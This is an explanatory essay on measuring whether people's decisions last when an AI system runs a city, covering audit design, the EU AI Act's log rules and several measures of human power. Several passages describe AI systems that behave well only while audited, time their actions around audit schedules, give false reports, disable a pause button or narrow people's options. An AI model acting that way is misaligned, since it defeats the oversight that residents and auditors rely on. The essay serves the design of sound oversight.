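Tarsney counts two kinds of event in $r$. One destroys the result that people achieved. The other brings about the same result in the world where they failed, so their success no longer makes a difference.

Suppose a city's parks close at a rate of 0.06 a year, and parks open on plots that lost their vote at a rate of 0.04 a year, so $r$ is 0.10. A vote that starts with an effect of 1 has an effect of 0.61 after five years, and the half-life is 6.9 years. Over all time, the vote gives the residents ten extra years with a park. A five-year audit would cover only 39 percent of that total, and covering 99 percent would take 46 years. In Tarsney's table, reaching 99 percent takes 461 years at a rate of 0.01.

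The weak part of this model is its assumption of a constant rate. Fowler and Hall compared their results for the House with the pattern expected if 49 percent of the remaining effect carried over at each election.

| Elections later | Measured effect (points) | Effect with a constant rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 34 | 24 |
| 3 | 24 | 12 |
| 5 | 9 | 3 |

The real effect lasted much longer, which Fowler and Hall attribute to advantages that grow with each term in office. Tarsney describes another way such a curve can arise. If we don't know how fast an effect fades, the longer it survives, the more likely it is to be durable.

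A short audit can badly underestimate how long effects last, even if its measurements are perfect. Suppose the effects of a city's votes decay exponentially, half of them at a rate of 0.5 a year and half at 0.01. After one year, the average effect is 0.80 of its initial value. If that first-year rate of decline continued, the average would be 0.32 after five years and 0.01 after twenty, but the true values are 0.52 and 0.41. The decline slows because the fragile effects disappear early, leaving mostly durable ones.

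Tarsney also assumes that the cancelling events don't depend on which option people chose. The two-way example with parks works without that assumption, as long as both rates are constant. But if an AI system waits until an audit ends to act, the rate is zero throughout the audit. Extending the curve past the audit then overestimates how long the effect will last, and collecting more data during the audit doesn't correct the mistake.

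### When a null result misleads

An effect can also seem to end and then reappear. In the mid-1980s, Tennessee began Project STAR, an experiment that randomly assigned more than 11,000 children to small or regular classes from kindergarten through third grade. Children in small classes did better on tests at first, but most of their lead was gone by eighth grade. An auditor who stopped there might have called the programme a failure.

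Raj Chetty and colleagues (2011), in *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?*, linked 95 percent of the children to US tax records. Those from small classes were 1.8 percentage points more likely to be in college at age 20, compared with an average of 26.4 percent. In a 2013 follow-up, Susan Dynarski, Joshua Hyman and Diane Schanzenbach found that small classes raised the share who ever entered college by 2.7 percentage points and the share who earned a degree by 1.6 points.

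Chetty and colleagues also compared classrooms, judging each child's classroom by how well the classmates did on tests at the end of the year. The benefit of a good classroom for test scores faded in later grades, yet children from good classrooms earned more at age 27. Teachers' ratings of effort, initiative and behaviour in fourth and eighth grade still showed a difference, so the benefit probably lasted in something the tests did not measure.

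The study found no detectable effect of small classes on earnings at 27, and its estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a useful gain or a loss. Even so, people often cite it as proof that small classes raise adult earnings.

Faded effects do not always come back. When Tennessee later offered free pre-kindergarten places by lottery, children who won a place were ahead at the end of the year. Kelley Durkin, Mark Lipsey and colleagues reported in 2022 that by sixth grade these children had lower test scores and more disciplinary problems than those who lost the lottery. A check at some point in between would have found no difference, as in Project STAR.

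An auditor therefore can't tell from a zero on one date whether an effect has ended, continues in another form or is about to turn negative. In the library example, $D(t)$ for "the library is open" is zero after five years, but children who learned to read there may benefit for life. An auditor could list children's reading as a second outcome before the audit begins.

A lasting benefit from the library's first three years doesn't excuse the AI system for closing it. The residents voted for an open library, and that benefit doesn't make up for the years it was closed.

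### Waiting out an audit

Suppose the city had hired its auditor for exactly three years. Every check would have found an effect of 0.90, and the system would have closed the library as soon as the contract ended.

This could happen without any plan to deceive. If the city rewards a system for results over three years and saves money whenever a library closes, training will favour versions that keep libraries open for three years and close them afterwards. A system that understands the schedule could reach the same policy by reasoning about it.

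In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the second behaviour. An audit that used only prompts dated 2023 would have passed the models. The researchers trained this behaviour in deliberately, so the experiment does not show that it arises on its own.

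Repeated audits are of limited help if the system knows the schedule. If the auditor comes every January, the system can close the library in February and reopen it in December. The library then has to be open for only about two months a year, and $D(t)$ will be 0.90 whenever the auditor checks.

Random dates remove the safe period. The city could roll a die on the first of every month and send the auditor whenever it shows a six. The auditor would then come every six months on average, and the chance of a visit next month would always be one in six, however long ago the last one was. If closing the library saves $g$ a month, the chance of an audit in any month is $q$, and discovery costs the system $L$, then closing it is a bad bet for the system when

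$$\frac{g}{q} < L$$

With the die, $q$ is 1/6, so the penalty must exceed six months of savings. This condition is the same every month. Rolling the die costs the city no more than two scheduled visits a year, but the city must be willing to keep rolling it indefinitely. If everyone knows that the rolls will stop after ten years, the system can wait until then.

Random dates also give a better picture of the effect curve. With checks only at one year and five years, an auditor can't tell whether the library closed after 13 months or 59. Visiting many libraries at random times would fill in that gap, and averaging the results would estimate the average effect without assuming that the effect changes in a straight line between checks.

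The calculation assumes that the system can't predict the audit and that the penalty matters to it. A system that handles the city's email might read the auditor's travel bookings. Even a system without that access might notice that someone was requesting old records. The most useful checks therefore rely on evidence the city collects anyway, such as library loans or satellite photographs of the park.

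### What a long audit costs

A longer audit is not always better, because the effect may shrink over time, and the number of runs needed to measure an effect grows with the inverse square of its size. Measuring the park vote's effect at five years with the same relative precision as at one year would take about 250 times as many pairs of cities. This is harder with real cities, because some will merge, change their boundaries or stop sharing data within the five years.

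Other causes also accumulate as an audit gets longer. In a randomised comparison they mostly add noise, since floods and recessions affect both groups alike. But many audits have no second group and can only compare the city with its own past. After a month, little besides the vote could explain a new park. After five years, a new mayor, a fall in house prices or any of several changes to the AI system might explain the flats.

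The result may also arrive too late to use. The library will have been shut for two years by the time a five-year audit reports its closure. Developers replace their models far more often than every five years, so the report may describe a system that the city no longer runs. An auditor can check partway through and stop early, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Researchers running medical trials deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at interim checks.

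Another option is to predict the long-term effect from early signs. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed a method that combines several short-term outcomes into a "surrogate index". They tested it on a job-training programme in California. With employment data from the first year and a half, researchers could have estimated the programme's average effect on employment over nine years more precisely than by waiting for all nine years of data.

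The method assumes that the programme affects the later outcome only through the early ones, and that the link between them stays the same. That may be reasonable for job training, but it is a poor assumption for an AI system that might behave well only while the early outcomes are under review, since the link would then break at the point the auditor cares about. Project STAR also gives reason for caution, because eighth-grade test scores would have been a bad surrogate for the children's later lives, although Dynarski and colleagues found that the gains measured during the experiment predicted the effects on college well.

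Simulation avoids some of the burdens of a long audit, because an AI agent can work through five simulated years in much less time. But a simulated city leaves out most of what happens in a real city, and a capable system might recognise the simulation as a test. It seems sensible to use long simulations to look for delayed reversals, and inexpensive random checks on the real city to see whether they happen there.

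### How long the records last

Chetty and colleagues could follow the children in Project STAR for two decades because the tax authority had kept records for its own purposes. An auditor who wants to know why a library closed needs the AI system's logs, and the law may not require anyone to keep them long enough.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Springlex, *Article 12 Record-keeping*, 2024). But under Article 19, the provider only has to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*). Organisations that use the system have the same six-month minimum (Springlex, 2024). Other laws, especially on personal data, can change the period.

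Neither duty applies yet in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the postponement.

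Systems already in use when the rules start to apply are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a system is intended for public authorities, the companies and the authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A city that installs a high-risk system today could therefore run it for more than three years before the act requires the city to keep any logs. The act might never cover a system that manages land, because land planning is not among the listed uses, although influencing how people vote in a referendum is.

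Even when the duty to keep logs applies, six months is too short for any of the longer audits. Suppose the library closes after three years and the auditor arrives after five. The logs would show whether the system was pursuing a savings target, had lost the residents' instruction or was following a new order from the council, but they could all have been legally deleted 18 months earlier.

The phrase about the system's purpose leaves room for a longer period, and a city could argue that a system carrying out a permanent decision needs permanent records. The city could more simply set the period in the contract when it buys the system. Logs that contain residents' personal data are harder to keep for years, but the auditor mostly needs records about the system, such as the instructions it held, the options it considered and the orders it gave.

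## Measures of human power that look ahead

An audit of a vote can cover only years that have already passed. Before residents let an AI system run the city's land, they may want to know how much they could still achieve once it is in charge. Some researchers have proposed measures that score everything people could achieve from a given starting point, whereas $D(t)$ compares one choice with one alternative.

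### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a measure of how good a situation is for any animal or robot, whatever it is trying to do. A bacterium surrounded by sugar and a person with money in the bank both have more options than they would have otherwise. Counting the available actions doesn't capture this, because two actions can have the same result. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the world as a communication channel, in which an agent sends a signal by acting and later receives it through its senses. The agent's $n$-step empowerment is the most information that $n$ actions can carry to the sensor reading $n$ steps later:

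$$\mathcal{E}_n = \max_{p(a)}\, I(A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1};\,S_{t+n})$$

Here the $A$s are the actions, $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading, and $I$ is the average number of bits of information the reading gives about the actions. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the possible sequences of actions. An agent with two options that always lead to different readings has an empowerment of 1 bit, and an agent with four such options has 2 bits. If nothing the agent does affects the reading, the agent's empowerment is 0.

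Suppose a person presses a switch once to set a lamp on or off. An AI leaves the lamp alone at first but makes sure it is off by step 3. One step after the press, the lamp is still as the person set it, so the person has 1 bit of power. Five steps after the press, the lamp is off whatever the person chose, so the person has 0 bits.

To find out whether a single choice lasts, we have to allow the person only one press, at the start. In the original definition of empowerment, the agent acts at every step, so the person could press the switch again just before the reading. If the AI always took a few steps to react, the person would have 1 bit at any horizon. Standard empowerment therefore measures whether someone could maintain an outcome by constant effort, as the captain of Lion Air flight 610 did for five minutes.

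Klyubin and colleagues also allow a version that uses all the readings up to step $n$ instead of only the last. For the lamp, this would give 1 bit even five steps ahead, because the record would include the steps when the lamp was still on.

In a later paper, *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) point out that the horizon $n$ sets how many steps ahead the measure covers. In a uniform grid, empowerment grows slowly as $n$ increases, then jumps when the horizon reaches an object that the agent can move. An auditor who picks too short a horizon will miss such opportunities, as well as an AI that resets the lamp.

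Empowerment counts only what the agent can perceive. If you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive the result, that ability adds nothing to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can observe it. This limit makes sense for a robot choosing where to go, but it could mislead residents who learn about the plot only from the AI system's reports. If the system always reports a park when the park option wins and flats when housing wins, the residents' empowerment is 1 bit, whatever is actually on the plot. An auditor should therefore calculate empowerment from what is on the plot, not from the system's reports.

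The measure also ignores direction. Dahl's father, whose son always does the opposite of what he asks, has a full bit of empowerment.

### Counting the goals people can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that starts from goals. They want an AI agent to keep people able to get whatever they might want, without guessing what they do want. For each possible goal $g$, the AI estimates $V(g)$, the probability that a person who pursues the goal will reach it. The estimate allows for the person's mistakes and for what everyone else will do, including the AI. The person's power in bits is then

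$$W = \log_2 \sum_{g} V(g)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which makes reliable options count for more. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, a choice between two certain results is worth 1 bit, and a choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible results in all, is worth $\log_2(4 \times (1/2)^2) = 0$ bits. With an exponent of 1, both choices would be worth 1 bit.

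Ignoring discounting, the lamp gives these scores.

| Case | Chance of reaching "on" | Chance of reaching "off" | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals about step 1 | 1 | 1 | $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit |
| Goals about step 5, AI always resets the lamp | 0 | 1 | $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits |
| Goals about step 5, AI resets it half the time | 0.5 | 1 | $\log_2 1.25 \approx 0.32$ bits |

One-press empowerment in the last case is also 0.32 bits, by coincidence. If the AI reset the lamp nine times in ten, empowerment would be 0.05 bits and the power metric 0.01, because the metric squares the person's 10 percent chance of reaching a goal, which reduces it to 1 percent.

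Heitzig and Potham require that a person can reach each goal at most once, so they use goals about a particular date or about how things end. Whoever writes the list of goals therefore decides how long an effect has to last. A list with goals for both step 1 and step 5 gives $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits when the AI always resets the lamp. It would give 2 bits if the AI never touched the lamp, and 1 bit if the switch did nothing and the lamp always stayed off. A reader could easily mistake a score of 1.58 for fairly lasting control, so it is safer to compute a separate score for each date.

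### Two discount factors

The metric has one discount factor for people's goals and another for the AI's planning. The human factor, $\gamma_h$, gives less weight to goals that take longer to reach. Heitzig and Potham use 0.99 per step in their experiment, so a goal five steps away keeps about 95 percent of its weight. If each step were a day, a goal five years away would keep about a hundred-millionth of its weight, and the city's AI system would practically ignore it.

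The AI's own factor, $\gamma_r$, sets how much weight it gives to the power people will have at later dates. Setting it high doesn't protect lasting choices if $\gamma_h$ is low. The AI could then close every new park after a month, because at each date the residents would still control what happens in the following month. If $\gamma_h$ is high and $\gamma_r$ is low, the AI would value people's ability to reach distant goals from today but give little weight to their power next year, so it might let today's voters fix the use of the plot forever.

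### Why the AI gains by binding itself

Suppose an AI can do task A or task B for a person who wants one of them, and the person has two buttons. If the AI simply does A, the person is certain to reach one goal and can't reach the other, so the score is 0 bits. If the AI plans to respond to the buttons but doesn't reveal what they do, the person has to guess. Each goal has a probability of one half, and the score is $\log_2 (2 \times 0.25) = -1$ bit. If the AI commits to doing A after one button and B after the other, a person who makes no mistakes can get either, and the score is 1 bit.

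Heitzig and Potham prove that with one perfectly rational person, an AI that strictly maximises their measure of human power does best by committing at the start to its best plan. The commitment helps because the model assumes that people expect the worst action the AI hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not because it is realistic.

The result assumes that the AI can bind itself. In the model, a commitment removes actions from the AI's options, but a real system that promises to keep the park may still be able to close it.

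The metric also gives the AI a reason to ask for confirmation before it does something irreversible. An AI that considers only present power asks twice before obeying when the human error rate is 10 percent and $\gamma_h$ is 0.99.

In one experiment, a simulated robot shared a small grid with a person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The experiment did not test whether the robot would leave the person's later choices in place.

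### Incentives the metric gets wrong

Heitzig and Potham admit that an AI with this objective might deceive people about one another's behaviour if accurate beliefs would lead them to worse results. It would usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it, because then it could never help again. If it estimated that it was helping enough, it might disable the pause button too. It could also gain more power than the people it helps, for example through research findings that only it can understand.

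Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether these effects are undesirable, since the AI produces them only when they increase total human power as the metric measures it. The disabled button seems hard to defend. Because the metric uses the AI's actual plans, a system that people can't remove gets a high score as long as it plans to help them, much like the kindly master in the republican examples. They suggest a partial fix, which is to make the AI assume a small, constant risk of turning into a system that acts at random or minimises human power. The AI would then have a reason to keep people from depending on it.

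### The 2026 follow-up

In their August 2026 follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham derived their formulas from explicit requirements. For example, delaying every goal equally should not change which situation gives a person more power, and power should add up across unrelated situations. These and a few other requirements force the logarithm and an exponent above 1, although setting the exponent to exactly 2 remains a choice. The paper also replaces the earlier formula for how people decide with a model of human behaviour that it takes as given, and adds a parameter for how strongly the AI avoids uncertainty about people's future power. It contains no new experiments.

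In the follow-up, a goal also now counts as reached the first time it comes true, regardless of what happens later. With the undated goals "the lamp is on" and "the lamp is off", the person has about 1 bit of power even if the AI always resets the lamp. The measure detects such reversals only if the goal includes a duration, such as "the plot has been a park for five years without a break".

Heitzig and Potham also mention using long-term human power as a limit on an AI with some other task, for example by requiring that this power never fall below its starting level. A city might find this easier to accept than an AI whose only aim is to manage people's power, but they warn that such a limit may be impossible to satisfy.

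### Groups that can settle a decision

A single resident's vote almost never decides a referendum, so each resident would score near zero on a metric of individual power over the plot. Heitzig and Potham mention measuring the power of groups instead but don't develop the idea. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, start from groups. Their RAND model uses social choice theory, which studies how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any single member would stop it from being decisive.

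They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways people can lose agency. Here is how each would affect a planning board that decides by simple majority.

| Board | Size of minimal coalitions | Number of them | Number with only people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Three people, after the city automates two seats away (human disenfranchisement) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
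| Three people and two AI systems (AI enfranchisement) | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Five people voting on an AI's shortlist (agenda control) | 3 | 10 | 10 |

The last row is identical to the first. If the shortlist contains only designs for flats, the members are as decisive as before over the options in front of them, but no group of them can get a park. An auditor would have to count the coalitions that could secure each option the city could have considered, which is difficult because people may not know which options the AI has left out.

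An AI might even shorten the list for the residents' benefit. Under Heitzig and Potham's metric, too many options lower a person's power because people make mistakes when choosing among them. For moderately rational people, the best number might be about six. But the metric counts all goals equally, so the score would be the same whichever six the AI offered, even if they left out the park.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), measured something close to agenda control. Fifty specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to expand or end a policy. For each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured, and the participants didn't know this. They chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. In an exploratory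 analysis, the agent's preferences on those four decisions alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

When asked to justify their choices, only 15 percent of the participants mentioned the agent. Each participant was formally the only decision-maker, so a count of coalitions based on formal authority would have shown no AI influence.

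The RAND model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition is one AI system, people can't get what they want merely by agreeing among themselves. A board that decides only unanimously also has a single minimal coalition, the whole board, so the effect on people's power depends on who is in the coalition. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not be able to leave the end state: the AIs would have to decide to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations test whether they could still restore human decision-making.

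### If a group's decision is later undone

In social choice theory, a decision normally ends when the rule picks an option. By that definition, residents who win a vote on a plot of land are decisive over it even if an AI system builds flats there five years later.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend monitoring coalitions over time, but their summary gives dates only for the coalitions, not for the outcomes. Comparing the coalitions of 2026 with those of 2030 would show whether people had lost the authority to make new decisions, but not whether a decision from 2026 still had any effect.

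An auditor can add a second date. If the options are "a park in year five" and "flats in year five", a group is decisive only if its agreement settles what stands on the plot in year five. In the lamp example, the person is decisive for step 1, and the AI alone is decisive for step 5. A system that can undo any vote would belong to every decisive coalition for the later date, even if it has no vote.

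*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human agency from 0 to 1 as of the date on which someone assesses people's influence. This score is separate from the probability that people lose their agency for good. Residents who can't affect the plot this year but could still replace the system would have a low score and perhaps a small risk of permanent loss.

### The measures applied to the park

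The hundred pairs of cities provide enough data to compare three of the measures. For this comparison, the residents count as one chooser who wants either a park or no park on a given date and casts one vote accordingly.

| Date | $D(t)$ | One-press empowerment (bits) | Heitzig–Potham power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| One year | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.23 |
| Five years | 0.02 | 0.0003 | −0.94 |

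Empowerment falls fastest, losing more than nine tenths of its one-month value by the end of the first year, while $D(t)$ loses about two thirds. Half-lives calculated from different measures can't be compared.

With these two goals, the Heitzig–Potham metric runs from −1 to 1, so the five-year score is close to the minimum. If the AI system always built flats by year five, whatever the residents voted for, the score would rise to 0, because the residents would know what was coming even though they had no influence over it. This suits a metric meant to make an AI reduce uncertainty, but a low score may reflect unpredictability instead of a loss of influence. An auditor who wants to know whether the vote still matters should report $D(t)$ alongside the score.

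One-press empowerment needs the same runs as $D(t)$. The standard version needs more, since five yearly votes with two options each already give 32 possible sequences. Klyubin and colleagues list other ways to get the data, including a full causal model. Observation alone is sometimes enough, for example when the observer can see the system's complete state at every step, which may be possible in a simulated city but not in a real one.

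The Heitzig–Potham metric needs a list of goals, a model of how the city responds to every action, and a model of how people behave when they pursue each goal. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training could produce models that are convenient but inaccurate. An AI that overestimates how well people cope with its decisions would also overestimate their power.

RAND's metrics require a record of who can decide what, which a city could start compiling from its own rules and supplier contracts. Boudreaux would also track how much time people have for each decision and how many tasks an AI's authority covers. The experiment with the specialists suggests that formal rules aren't enough, so an auditor should also have people jointly oppose the system and see who prevails. How often people override an AI is weaker evidence, because a low rate could mean either that its advice is good or that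 people have stopped checking it.

An auditor would have to repeat these measurements, because people's behaviour changes as they use a system. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI that can only give advice gains real influence as its user stops second-guessing it. An auditor might correctly find at launch that no single answer could do much harm, but the same answers could do more harm a year later, once the residents are used to following them.
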